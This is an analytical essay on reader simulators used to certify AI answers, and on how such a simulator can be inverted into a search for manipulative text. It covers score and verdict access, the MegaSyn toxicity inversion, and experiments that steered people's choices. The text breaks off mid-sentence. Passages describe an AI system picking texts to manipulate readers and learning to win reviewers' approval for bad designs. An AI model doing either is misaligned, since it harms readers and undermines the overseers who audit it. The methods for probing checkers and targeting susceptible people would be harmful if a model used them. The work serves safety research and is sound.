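# Accurate simulators of human responses as tools for manipulation

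## What a reader simulator is and how it could certify a text

A reader simulator is a model that takes a text, and perhaps some facts about a reader, and predicts what the reader will believe, feel and do after reading it. Social scientists already build such models from large language models, mostly to estimate how people would answer a survey or behave in an experiment. An AI developer could use one for safety, by predicting how people would respond to an assistant's answers and withholding the harmful answers before anyone read them. But someone who wants to deceive or exploit a reader could use the same predictions to choose the answer that would influence the reader most.

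### The guaranteed-safe proposal

The idea of checking an answer against a model of its effects comes from a wider programme described in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that developers of safety-critical AI systems should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee, much as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants must certify that their products are safe. It argues that testing alone cannot provide this guarantee, because testers can find failures but cannot show that none remain. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

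Three parts produce the guarantee. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and how uncertain that description is. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system, or a single output, against the specification and returns a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. In one of the paper's examples, the outputs are DNA sequences for a laboratory to synthesise. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, the specification rules out sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a toxin, and the system has to show for each sequence that the risk stays below a bound. The guarantee holds only relative to the world model, so if the model is wrong about disease, a sequence with a valid proof can still be lethal.

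Without a world model, a verifier can check only rules about inputs and outputs, such as "never name a lender". Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a robust rule against a chatbot giving harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, since whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts outside the text. For an assistant that outputs only text, most of those facts concern the reader, because text that isn't run as code can do harm only through someone's response to it. The world model for such an assistant therefore has to be largely a model of readers.

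This is also where the programme looks weakest. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, and add that such a model would itself amount to artificial general intelligence. A language model imitating people is in effect a trained black-box simulator, which their six-step scale of world models places one step above having no world model. They propose that the world model list a set of ways each person might behave, instead of making a single prediction, and that the verifier clear the output for every one of them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees among its research directions, but acknowledges that they remain hard to construct.

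### The simulator and the certificate

An invented case makes the idea concrete. A man tells an assistant that he owes £9,000 after a year of online betting, that a lender has offered him another £3,000, and asks whether he should take it. The assistant has drafted three answers:

- Answer A sets out what the loan would cost, advises against it, and tells him how to reach a free debt-advice service and block betting sites.
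- Answer B explains that one loan at a lower rate can replace several dearer ones and bring down his monthly payments.
- Answer C tells him that his family would be ashamed of him and that only a weak man would borrow again.

Let x stand for a text and u for a reader, described by whatever facts the simulator has. The simulator's output, S(x, u), is a probability distribution over the responses that reader u might make to text x. The developer marks some of those responses as harmful. Write h(x, u) for the total probability that S(x, u) gives to the harmful ones. A text x then earns a certificate with limit e, for a set of readers U, when

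h(x, u) ≤ e for every u in U.

A checker combines a simulator with such a limit and accepts or rejects texts accordingly. In the terms of the guaranteed-safe proposal, S is the world model, the list of harmful responses and the limit e form the specification, and the verifier compares h with e.

That last step is easy by the standards of formal verification, at least for one finished text and one reader, because it doesn't require proving anything about the inside of the neural network that wrote the text. If the simulator produces sample responses instead of probabilities, the verifier can count the harmful ones. If none of 149 samples is harmful, the verifier can conclude with 95% confidence that h is below 2%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such samples.

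Deciding what counts as harm is harder. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition in which an event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better one. For the man with the debts, the default might be his position if he borrows nothing more. Under the second condition, the answer has not harmed him if he would have taken the loan whatever the assistant wrote, although a simple count of loans taken would include his. A developer could allow for this by comparing h for the draft answer with h for some reference reply, such as a bare referral to debt advice. A limit on h alone is stricter, because it makes the developer answerable for everything harmful that the reader does next.

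### Populations and individuals

A population simulator predicts how responses are distributed across a group. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026), for instance, evaluates predictions of how answers to a survey question are distributed within each demographic group, such as people aged 30 to 49. An individual simulator predicts one person's responses, and researchers often call it a digital twin or, as in *Who are you?* (2026), a clone.

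There are three common ways to build a reader simulator. The cheapest is to give an ordinary language model a persona (a short description of age, occupation and background) and ask it to respond as that person would. Pooling many personas produces a population simulator. The second is to fine-tune a language model on records of what people did. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a model trained on 2.9 million responses by 400,491 participants in 210 social-science experiments, though its makers judged it mainly on group distributions. The third is to base the simulation on an interview. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 1,000 simulations of real individuals, built from survey answers and transcripts of two-hour interviews. The transcripts go straight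 into the model's prompt, and *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) puts them at about 6,500 words each. The measured accuracy of all these methods varies a good deal.

The choice between them can decide whether a text is certified. Suppose nine in ten people who ask about such a loan have stopped betting, and one in ten still bets every day. Harm here means that the reader takes the loan and bets any of it within thirty days, and the limit e is 2%. Both the man and the numbers below are invented.

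| Predicted chance of harm | Has stopped betting | Still bets daily | Average over the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.3% | 1.6% | 0.43% |
| Answer B | 0.8% | 11% | 1.82% |
| Answer C | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.30% |

Answer B is true, and useful to most of the people who would read it. A population simulator that gave one figure for the whole group would pass it at 1.82%. Requiring h to stay below the limit for every reader covered would reject it, because of the people who still bet. But a population simulator can apply that requirement only if it separates readers by whether they still bet, and a persona made of age and occupation does not. An individual simulator might identify whether this man still bets, but it would first need a lot of information about him.

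### Persuasion and manipulation

Answer C has the best numbers in the table, but most people would object to it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, provides terms for describing the objection. It defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation is persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. It includes deception but not coercion, which restricts a person's options by force, or nudging, which changes how the options are presented.

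Akbulut and colleagues also separate two harms. Manipulation always does process harm, because it subverts the person's deliberation. It does outcome harm only if the person ends up believing or doing something against their own interest. Answer C does process harm but no outcome harm. Their experiments suggest that measuring one harm is no substitute for measuring the other. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers told it to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a goal to argue for. The two versions shifted participants' policy opinions about equally often, and appeals to guilt or fear were associated with less belief change.

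The line between manipulation and other persuasion is disputed, even within one company. King (2026), announcing the same study for DeepMind in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, described harmful manipulation as exploiting people's vulnerabilities to trick them into harmful choices. Answer C doesn't fit that description, because it leads to a good choice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding, but notes that researchers disagree about how to tell it from legitimate influence. Answer C might not fit this description either, because people usually notice when they are being shamed.

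Philosophers have also struggled to define manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most of the rival accounts by what they treat as essential: bypassing reason, trickery, or pressure. If manipulation has to be covert, guilt trips and nagging don't count. If any non-rational influence is manipulation, then so are graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. Defining manipulation as trickery leaves out peer pressure. Defining it as either trickery or pressure covers more cases but doesn't explain why the two belong together. Philosophers also disagree about framing. More patients seem to accept an operation when they hear of a 90% survival rate than a 10% fatality rate, and a surgeon has to put one of the two first. An assistant that quotes default rates on loans has to make the same kind of choice.

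A simulator does not settle this dispute, because S(x, u) as defined so far covers what the reader does but not how he came to do it. To exclude answer C, a developer has to add a criterion for how the reader reaches his decision. The developer could restrict the text, for example by banning appeals to shame, or could extend the simulated response to include whether the reader would still endorse his decision after learning how the text had influenced him. Either way, the developer takes a side in the dispute, and anyone on the other side has grounds to reject the certificate.

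### What the certificate would state

With a ban on shaming in place, answer A is the only one of the three that passes. Its certificate would read roughly as follows:

> For every adult user who reports gambling debts, simulator S predicts at most a 2% chance that the user, after reading answer A, takes the offered loan and gambles any of it within thirty days. Answer A contains no appeal to shame.

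Each phrase in the certificate limits what it covers. It does not cover the man's wife if he forwards the answer to her, or despair, or a loan he takes in the sixth week. If S is wrong about people who bet daily, the certificate does not bound their real risk. It also covers only one message, so thirty replies, each certified at 2%, could together carry a 45% chance of harm if the risks are independent.

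*Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (Picano and Niyato, 2026) builds something close to such a certificate for whole conversations. It divides a user's relationship with a companion chatbot into five stages, from using it as a tool to letting it displace other people, and counts only the last stage as harm. A "user response model" gives the probability of moving between stages, depending on the type of reply and how susceptible the user is. Since nobody knows the right model, the system keeps three candidates, with parameters up to 25% away from the nominal values. These are a small version of the set of possible behaviours that Dalrymple and colleagues recommended. The system may choose a type of reply only if some plan starting with that reply keeps the chance of harm over the next eight turns below a tolerance under all three models.

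In simulated conversations of thirty turns, a policy that always chose the type of reply rated most useful brought 99.8% of users to the harmful stage. With a tolerance of 5% and plans two turns long, the system reduced that share to 2.7%, and the average usefulness score fell from 1.0 to 0.67. The tolerance did not cap the total share of users harmed. A simpler rule, which took the most useful permitted reply at each turn, harmed 6.3% of users at a tolerance of 5% and 31.7% at 20%. The users were also simulated, with behaviour calibrated on summary statistics from real conversations, and Picano and Niyato say that the method still needs validation on records of real people over time.

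In about one turn in twenty, their system found no type of reply that met the bound. The same could happen with the man and his loan. If he is already close to accepting it, his predicted risk may stay above 2% whatever the developer's system sends him, and even if it sends nothing. The developer then needs a fallback message, perhaps a standing offer to connect him with a human debt adviser, which has to be sent without a certificate.

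## How a harm checker becomes a search for manipulative text

A checker that rejects answer B for the man with gambling debts has to predict that answer B makes people like him more likely to borrow and bet. A lender looking for customers would pay for the same prediction, and wouldn't need a different model to get it. The argument that certification and manipulation draw on one model has four premises:

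1. To certify texts usefully, a reader simulator must predict correctly how readers' responses change when the text changes.
2. Such predictions rank texts by how likely each is to produce a given response.
3. The harmful responses on the developer's list include some that a person exploiting readers would want.
4. A ranking of texts, together with a program that writes many candidate texts, is an optimizer. It finds texts that produce the chosen response more often than an ordinary text would.

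If all four hold, anyone with a useful checker and a text generator can search for text that causes the harm the developer built the checker to prevent.

Few people would dispute the last premise, since any language model can write a thousand versions of a message. The first is more open to dispute, because a checker can be valid without being informative. A checker that rejects every text never certifies a harmful one, but it contains no knowledge of readers. A less extreme checker with a 2% limit might establish that answer A harms at most 1% of readers, but not whether answer B harms 3% or 30%, since it would reject B either way. It could not help anyone choose between answer B and something worse. How dangerous a checker is therefore depends partly on how finely it predicts harm above its limit. But a developer would probably start from a general simulator that covers the whole range,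 because records of how people respond to all sorts of text are the natural training data.

The certifier takes a text x and checks whether h(x, u) ≤ e for every reader u in U. The manipulator chooses a response and searches for the text x that maximizes g(x, u), the probability that the simulator gives that response. If the chosen response is the harm on the developer's list, g and h are the same function. The manipulator needs only one text that works on one reader, so any pair of text and reader that fails the certifier's check is a success for the manipulator.

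The two tasks are even more similar when a developer wants a guarantee for a whole assistant instead of a single answer. The developer then has to show that h stays below e for every text the assistant could write, which means bounding the maximum of h over those texts. A manipulator tries to find that same maximum. A developer who tests an assistant by searching for its worst possible answers is therefore running the manipulator's search, though for a good reason, and ends up with a file of the worst answers.

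A searcher can also keep the same text and vary the reader. Answer B was far riskier for daily gamblers than for people who had stopped betting. A lender who knew this could use Answer B unchanged if it had a list of people who still bet.

The same argument supports two claims that people often confuse: that people could misuse a simulator to manipulate others, and that an AI system containing a simulator could manipulate its readers without being asked to. Misuse requires a person with a motive and some access to the simulator. Manipulation by the AI requires only that the system select texts that produce some response, and that manipulation happens to be a way of producing it. Restricting access to the simulator helps prevent misuse, but it doesn't prevent manipulation by an AI system that already contains one.

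### How much a search gains

The simplest search is best-of-n selection, in which the searcher generates n candidate texts and keeps the one with the highest predicted effect. A short calculation shows how much this gains. Let the true effect of a text be the percentage of readers who give the chosen response after reading it. Across the candidates, true effects have a standard deviation s, and their correlation with the simulator's predictions is r. Assume that true and predicted effects follow a joint normal distribution. A text whose prediction lies z standard deviations above the average then has an expected true effect r × s × z above the average. The highest of n independent predictions lies, on average, m(n) standard deviations above the mean, where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. So

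gain = r × s × m(n).

Suppose the average candidate leads 10% of readers to take a loan and s is 2 percentage points, so about two-thirds of the candidates fall between 8% and 12%. With r = 0.5, the best of 12 candidates gains about 1.6 points and the best of 1,000 gains about 3.2. The table gives the gain in percentage points for a few other cases.

| Candidates (n) | m(n) | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
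|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.63 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 6.9 |

A gain of 3.2 percentage points would barely change any one reader's chance of borrowing, but a lender who sent the chosen message to a million people would expect about 32,000 more borrowers.

Extra candidates bring quickly diminishing returns, because m(n) grows only about as fast as the square root of the logarithm of n. Going from 12 candidates to 1,000 only doubles the gain. But the gain is proportional to the simulator's accuracy, r, so a searcher with a very accurate simulator (r = 0.9) gets almost as much from 12 texts as a searcher with a mediocre one (r = 0.5) gets from 1,000. Work that makes a simulator better at telling harmful texts from harmless ones will usually raise r, which also makes the simulator a better tool for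 manipulation.

The formula also applies to the developer. If the assistant writes twelve drafts and the developer sends the one with the lowest predicted harm, average harm falls by the same 1.6 points, provided it was high enough to start with. But lowering the average isn't enough for a certificate, which has to bound the risk of a particular text.

The simulator adds less to misuse than the table suggests, because the searcher could guess which candidate is most persuasive himself or ask an ordinary language model to pick. If these guesses have a correlation r₀ with the true effects, the simulator adds only (r − r₀) × s × m(n). With r₀ = 0.3 and 1,000 candidates, the searcher would gain 1.9 points without the simulator and another 1.3 with it.

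The calculation depends on several assumptions, some of them doubtful. Percentages cannot fall below zero or rise above a hundred, so a normal distribution is at best a rough fit. If a few texts have unusually large effects and the simulator can identify them, the true gain is larger than the formula predicts. The formula also assumes that the candidates are independent, but a language model that writes a thousand versions of one message will produce many near-copies, which makes the effective n smaller. Finally, s depends on the subject. If nothing anyone writes would change a reader's mind about borrowing, s is close to zero and even a perfect simulator adds almost nothing.

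The assumption most likely to fail is that r is the same for extreme texts as for ordinary ones. Searching for high predictions favours both texts that move readers and texts whose effect the simulator overestimates. If the simulator's predictions are as widely spread as the true effects, the best of 1,000 candidates at r = 0.5 has a predicted gain of 6.5 points and a true gain of 3.2. A more intensive search could select texts that score highly only because of the simulator's errors and have no effect on people. Experiments are needed to measure how well the gains transfer to real readers.

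### What each level of access gives a searcher

The formula assumes score access, in which someone else runs the simulator and returns its numerical predictions to the searcher. The searcher can rank candidate texts, rewrite the best ones and submit them again, but the provider can charge for queries, limit them, record them and decide which numbers to return. The full distribution S(x, u) lets the searcher rank texts by any response the simulator covers, while h alone lets the searcher rank them only by the harms on the list. A score for gambling risk would be very useful to the lender but of little use to someone selling fake medicine.

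Someone who has the simulator's weights can score as many candidate texts as their hardware allows, with nobody watching. They can calculate how each small change to a text alters the prediction, and use this to improve the text instead of only choosing among finished ones. They can also train a text generator to write high-scoring text at the first attempt, or retrain the simulator on data about new readers. The best-of-n gain is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what they can achieve.

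Verdict access, where the searcher learns only whether the checker accepts or rejects a text, can still help him find harmful text, because a rejection reveals that the text scored above the limit. Suppose that the checker rejects the 5% of candidates with the highest predicted harm. The predictions for rejected texts then average 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. With r = 0.5 and s = 2 points, a searcher who submits candidates until one is rejected gains about 2.1 points, after about twenty submissions. Numerical scores for twenty candidates would have gained him 1.9. Verdicts are therefore as useful to him as scores for finding a text above the limit, but they don't help him choose among the texts that exceed it. Of 1,000 candidates, about fifty would be rejected, and he could not tell which of them was the most effective. With scores, he would gain 3.2 points.

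Someone whose messages have to pass the checker can instead write candidates he already believes are persuasive and discard those the checker rejects. The remaining candidates manipulate readers in ways the specification doesn't cover. Answer C would have passed until the developer banned appeals to shame. It would also have carried a certificate, which might make readers trust it more.

Users who see only verdicts can also learn more than the developer intended if they can choose the settings. A user who can set the limit e can repeat the query at different limits, and ten verdicts are enough to locate h to within about a tenth of a percentage point. A user who can change the description of the reader can find out which kinds of people a text works on. To prevent both, the developer has to fix the limit and choose which reader the checker considers.

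### A precedent from chemistry

Drug designers have already inverted a model that predicts toxicity in this way. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company. Its program MegaSyn generates new molecules and scores them with trained predictors. Normally the score rises with a molecule's predicted activity against a disease target and falls with its predicted toxicity. A Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the company to speak about how someone might misuse such technology. The company's scientists say they had never thought about this before. To prepare, they chose to "invert this logic" by rewarding toxicity as well as activity. They also steered the program towards compounds like VX, a nerve agent that kills in doses of 6 to 10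 milligrams.

In less than six hours on one of the company's servers, MegaSyn generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included VX and many other known chemical weapons, although the training data contained none of these nerve agents. The predictor rated some of the new molecules as more toxic than any publicly known agent.

The company already knew the chemistry it needed for this. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the team had earlier used MegaSyn to look for medicines that inhibit the same enzyme as VX, because such drugs can help people with Alzheimer's disease. Similarly, an accurate model of how gamblers decide whether to borrow would help both a debt adviser and a lender.

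Von Csefalvay (2022), though a critic of the paper, calls it common knowledge in the field that anyone can turn an algorithm that minimises toxicity into one that maximises it, and estimates that this takes a few hours and about $100 of cloud computing. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational methods for designing cancer drugs, points out that nobody synthesised or tested the molecules. The experiment therefore showed how easily a team can redirect a generator, but not whether the new molecules are toxic. The appearance of VX is some evidence that the search can find toxic molecules, though the team had steered it towards compounds like VX. Urbina and colleagues also report that the new molecules lay in a region of chemical space entirely separate from the pesticides, pollutants and drugs in the toxicity model's data, so their predicted toxicity is an extrapolation.

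Toxicity filters, the obvious safeguard, have the same dual use. *HybridMolGen*, which presents a more recent molecule generator, acknowledges that its method could produce poisons and responds with compulsory toxicity filters, including one that predicts the lethal dose in rats. Urbina's team had used a lethal-dose predictor to find its toxic molecules. If users can separate the released filter from the generator, they can use it to search for poisons.

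The biggest of several differences between molecules and text is that a predicted molecule still has to be made, which makes text the more worrying case. Kosal, an expert quoted in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* (2024), says that even known chemicals are difficult to make and safely handle, and that new ones are harder because nobody has studied their properties. Chemists with peaceful aims face the same obstacle. In *Enhanced Antiviral Activity of Novel Umifenovir Derivatives against SARS-CoV-2*, researchers used MegaSyn to look for antiviral drugs and picked two of its 200 designs to synthesise and test. A search for text produces a finished message that costs almost nothing to send. The sender may learn within hours how many people responded, and can use their responses to correct the simulator's mistakes.

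Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) note in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* that the methods for making traditional chemical weapons are known, and easier to use than new ones would be. Von Csefalvay adds that nobody needs anything deadlier than VX. Fraudsters also have scripts that already work, which limits how much a simulator could help them. But a familiar scam stops working on some people once they have read a warning about it, so fraudsters keep needing new texts. Poisoners have no such need for new molecules, because VX stays just as poisonous when people know about it.

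Von Csefalvay also observes that existing antidotes to nerve agents would work on new ones, because they treat the effect on the body regardless of which molecule caused it. A rule that lenders wait a week before paying out could protect the man with the debts in a similar way, by giving him time to reconsider the loan, whichever text had persuaded him to take it. But the rule would protect only against borrowing, and it is hard to think of an equivalent for a change in someone's political beliefs or an attachment to a chatbot.

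### Manipulation by the AI itself

The chemists inverted their model on purpose, but Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, are more concerned with AI systems that do something similar by accident. They use "human model" to mean any model that learns from what people say, do or approve of, or that imitates how people think. Much research on making advanced AI safe depends on such models, because human values are too complicated to write down. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that researchers should put more effort into approaches that don't use human models.

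One of Kumar and Garrabrant's reasons is that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space". The phrase refers to an imaginary map of all the ways to implement an AI system, where distance reflects how far a bug has moved the system from its intended design. Developers may miss the design they intended, so they want nearby designs to be safe too. A system that knows nothing about people can fail in many ways, but it can't use knowledge of their weaknesses against them. A system with a good psychological model can work out which mistakes its overseers are likely to make and which loopholes they will miss. Their toy example of a bug is an objective with the wrong sign. In chemistry, researchers made a similar change deliberately, with little work.

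Garrabrant later gave a different account of what "close" means. In Bensinger (2021), *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*, the transcript of a conversation with Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, he explains that his main worry is that overseers would not be able to tell a system that predicts people from one that manipulates them, rather than that the first will spontaneously become the second. He thinks that with enough work they might learn to distinguish a system reasoning about physics from one reasoning about people, but he is much less hopeful that they could tell whether a system models people to help them or to manipulate them.

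An assistant looking for the clearest explanation and one looking for the most effective lie would both score many drafts with the reader simulator and send the highest-scoring one, so their query records could look much alike. But if the simulator is a separate component, an overseer can at least check which reader response the assistant is selecting for, such as understanding the loan or taking it. Garrabrant's pessimism applies better when a single neural network both predicts the response and chooses the text, and the target isn't written down anywhere.

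The essay's other main concern is that human models make audits less independent. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an advanced AI that designs a transit system for a new city. When its developers test it on invented cities, the designs look sensible and come with persuasive evidence. If the AI has no model of people, a design that looks good probably is good, because the AI could only have produced it by knowing about transport. But an AI that can predict what people approve of may have found a design that pleases the reviewers and works badly. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, so a high mark is weaker evidence of what the student knows.

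An AI that learns what reviewers like can make their approval much less reliable. As a made-up example, suppose one design in ten is good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones. Half of the approved designs are then good. If the AI learns what reviewers like and they approve 60% of its bad designs, only one approved design in seven is good, even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

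Kumar and Garrabrant concede that avoiding human models reduces this problem but does not remove it. If reviewers reject flawed designs and developers keep adjusting the AI until its designs pass, the process gradually selects for designs that fool the reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker, because it acts only when people audit and revise the system, whereas an AI with a human model can select for approval each time it produces a design. In one reply to the essay, a commenter argues that no useful system can be wholly independent of its auditors, because an AI whose designs satisfy people must have some information about what people want.

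To check a certified assistant's certificate, the developer would do better to compare the simulator's predictions with something the assistant has not been selecting for, such as whether the man's debts have grown six months later. Asking readers afterwards whether the advice was fair and whether they regret following it is the natural check but a weaker one, because a good simulator predicts those answers too. If the assistant uses the simulator to pick its texts, it may find one that leads the man to borrow and also leaves him satisfied when the survey arrives.

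### Replies to the argument

One reader of *Thoughts on Human Models* thought its talk of closeness sounded like magical thinking. The reader imagined a data scientist at a police department who notices that detectives waste time on cases they will never solve. She wants to fit a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to past cases to predict which new ones they can solve. The reader asked whether anyone should stop her because her model is too close to one that plans the perfect crime.

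The regression example exposes a weakness in the phrase "design space". A regression has no goals and makes no plans, and no plausible bug would add them. A reader simulator on its own has none either. The comparison therefore counts against the claim that a predictive model is likely to become manipulative by itself, but it leaves open what happens when a developer connects one to a system that generates text and selects it for its effects.

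The comparison with the police model is less successful as a reply to the worry about misuse. A burglar who got hold of that model might learn, for example, that detectives solve few thefts in a certain district. He would not learn much, because the model uses a few broad features of a crime, some of which he cannot choose. The model also doesn't need to capture causes. If detectives solve fewer of the cases that victims report late, it can use that fact even if nobody knows whether the delay is the cause. A reader simulator differs in both respects. Its input is the text, which the searcher controls completely, and it is useful for certification only if it predicts what happens when the text changes. The searcher can also generate a thousand texts and use the one that the simulator predicts will work best, while a burglar has no similar way to test burglaries before choosing one.

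Another reply under the essay accepts much of its reasoning but argues that human models are unavoidable. Each bit of information about what people want halves the range of behaviour that an AI system might adopt. A useful system needs a great many bits, and a system that has them understands people well enough to model them. On this view, developers who avoid human models give up a lot of performance. That would be workable only if the whole world agreed to the same restraint, or if one developer were so far ahead that it had no competitors to fear. Kumar and Garrabrant admit most of the difficulty, noting that even the transit problem carries information about people, because the system has to be one that people will use.

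The growth of language models since then has strengthened this reply, because they learn from human writing, the kind of training data that Kumar and Garrabrant expected to produce human models. The reply changes the comparison a developer has to make, but it doesn't refute any of the four premises. The developer must now compare a language model that has some implicit knowledge of readers with the same model plus a dedicated simulator. In the formula, r₀ is already above zero, so a simulator that improves on it only slightly adds little danger, but one accurate enough to certify difficult cases might add much more.

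Shah objects to avoiding human models mainly because it would rule out a kind of oversight that he thinks could greatly reduce the risk. People would examine an AI system's reasoning as well as its results, and correct the reasoning when it goes wrong. Their corrections carry information about them, and the system will pick some of it up, so a developer who wants a system with no knowledge of people can't supervise it this way. The link between supervision and knowledge of people came partly from Garrabrant, and Shah said during the conversation that he hadn't appreciated it before. Garrabrant concluded that researchers should work on both approaches because their risks differ in kind. Shah thought the approach that relies on human oversight was far more likely to succeed, and would not have moved resources away from it.

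How much this matters depends on what the AI system is for. Shah guessed that supervising the reasoning of a system that does physics might give it ten times as much information about people, though he admitted to making up the number. For a system that does sales or marketing, the increase might be 1%, because it already learns about people from its work. He favoured steering AI development towards work such as physics and engineering. An assistant that advises people about their debts is much closer to sales than to physics, so its developer would gain almost no protection from leaving its reasoning unsupervised.

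## Experiments that used a learned model of people to steer them

Using a model of people to search for texts is dangerous only if those texts also work on real people. Several research teams have tested whether results found this way carry over. They typically fitted a model to people's ordinary behaviour, used it to search for inputs that would push behaviour in a chosen direction, and tried those inputs on new participants. Their models are much simpler than a reader simulator, and few of the inputs were text, but a manipulator would follow the same procedure to invert a checker.

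### Steering choices with rewards

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) first fit a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of what has happened so far, to records of people performing a task. At each step the network receives the person's last choice, the reward that followed and whatever is on the screen, and predicts the next choice. The researchers then freeze this network and train a second program, the adversary, to choose the rewards or images that come next. The adversary learns by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which it scores points when the simulated person behaves as the researchers want. This training requires far more trials than volunteers could provide, so the researchers run it on the simulation.

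In one task, participants chose 100 times between a square on the left and a square on the right, and each choice earned either a cent or nothing. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares would pay. It was designed to make people prefer one square, the target, but it had to set each square to pay on exactly 25 trials. The researchers fitted the network to data from 484 people who had played an ordinary version of the game, then tested the adversary on 157 others. These participants chose the target on 70% of trials, compared with 76.4% for the simulated player.

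The adversary achieved this by timing the rewards. It assigned rewards to the target when the participant was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the participant was likely to miss them. For example, some participants tried the other square, got nothing, and went back to the target on the next turn, so the adversary assigned the other square a reward on that turn. Every face that participants saw was accurate, but they saw a very selective sample of the rewards.

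This worked only because the network had captured how people in particular learn. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each option from the rewards it has brought. It steered Q-learners to the target on 73.4% of trials but simulated people on only 58.1%. The adversary trained on simulated people steered Q-learners to the target on only 55.2% of trials. Training an adversary on a plausible but wrong model of the player therefore lost most of the effect. The right model didn't have to be large, though, as the network fitted to people in this game had ten units, according to the paper's supplement.

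Another task measured how well people could hold back a habitual response. On each of 350 trials, participants saw one of two kinds of shape and had to press the space bar for the common kind, which made up 90% of trials, and do nothing for the rare kind. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it received no information about how a participant was doing. The researchers fitted the network to data from 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order. Participants made 9.5 errors on average with a random order, while the 139 people who faced the adversary's order made 11.7. The adversary moved rare shapes towards the end, when people in the training data made more mistakes, but spread them out enough that participants couldn't just stay alert for one short stretch.

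Two extra errors in 350 trials is a modest effect. This task resembles the use of a population simulator, because everyone faced an order chosen from group data alone. In the game with the squares, the network followed each participant's choices and the adversary adapted to them, which may be one reason the adversary had more influence there. The tasks differ in too many other ways to tell how much the adaptation contributed.

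The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round the participant received 20 units of money and could send some of it to a trustee. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the trustee chose how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a network to the choices of 232 people whose trustee had repaid random amounts, then used it to train two adversaries to play the trustee. One, trained to earn as much as possible, repaid generously at first, cut its repayments once people were investing more, and returned nothing in the last round. Against 209 participants, it earned significantly more than the random trustee had.

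The researchers trained the other adversary to make the two players' total earnings equal. Like the money-maximizing adversary, it made generous early repayments to people who invested little, but once they trusted it, it split the proceeds. With 155 participants, it left a smaller gap in earnings than either the random trustee or the money-maximizing adversary. The researchers only had to change the training score to turn an exploitative adversary into a fair one, much as the chemists using MegaSyn had changed a score to find poisons.

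A good way to judge how much a model adds to misuse is to compare it with what a clever person could achieve without it. Comparisons with a random trustee or a random order of shapes reveal little, since any salesman already knows to be generous at first. The game with the squares comes from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) launched in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* to compare models with human intuition. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* describes how teams designed reward schedules to bias people's choices as strongly as possible, using either mathematical models of choice or general psychological principles. Technion UK (2025), announcing the result, reported that mathematical models can be more effective than psychological intuition. A model's advantage could be smaller in persuasion, though, because most people have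 practised persuasion all their lives, while few have any experience of steering others with hidden rewards.

Average effects can also hide large differences between people. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues) studied adversarial steering in a two-option choice task and a task like the one with the rare shapes, using networks with four units. It classed 36% of participants as resistant, and these people had been close to indifferent between the options beforehand. A measure of each person's earlier behaviour predicted susceptibility with a correlation of −0.60. A manipulator could use such a measure to choose victims. As a defence, the paper proposes fitting the same small networks to a platform's records and flagging users whose behaviour has drifted outside the normal range.

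### Rewriting an AI's explanations

People who use AI to help make decisions often see an explanation beside the system's recommendation. If the system predicts that a defendant will reoffend, the explanation might show that his earlier convictions counted strongly towards the prediction and his age slightly against it. LIME and SHAP, two standard methods, score how strongly each feature of a case counted for or against the prediction. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested whether altering only these scores could steer people's decisions.

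Their behaviour model is a two-layer neural network that predicts a person's final decision. Its inputs are the features of the case x, the system's recommendation m, the explanation scores e, and the product of the features and the scores, which represents how an explanation redirects attention. To steer someone towards a target decision t, Li and Yin looked for new scores e′ that

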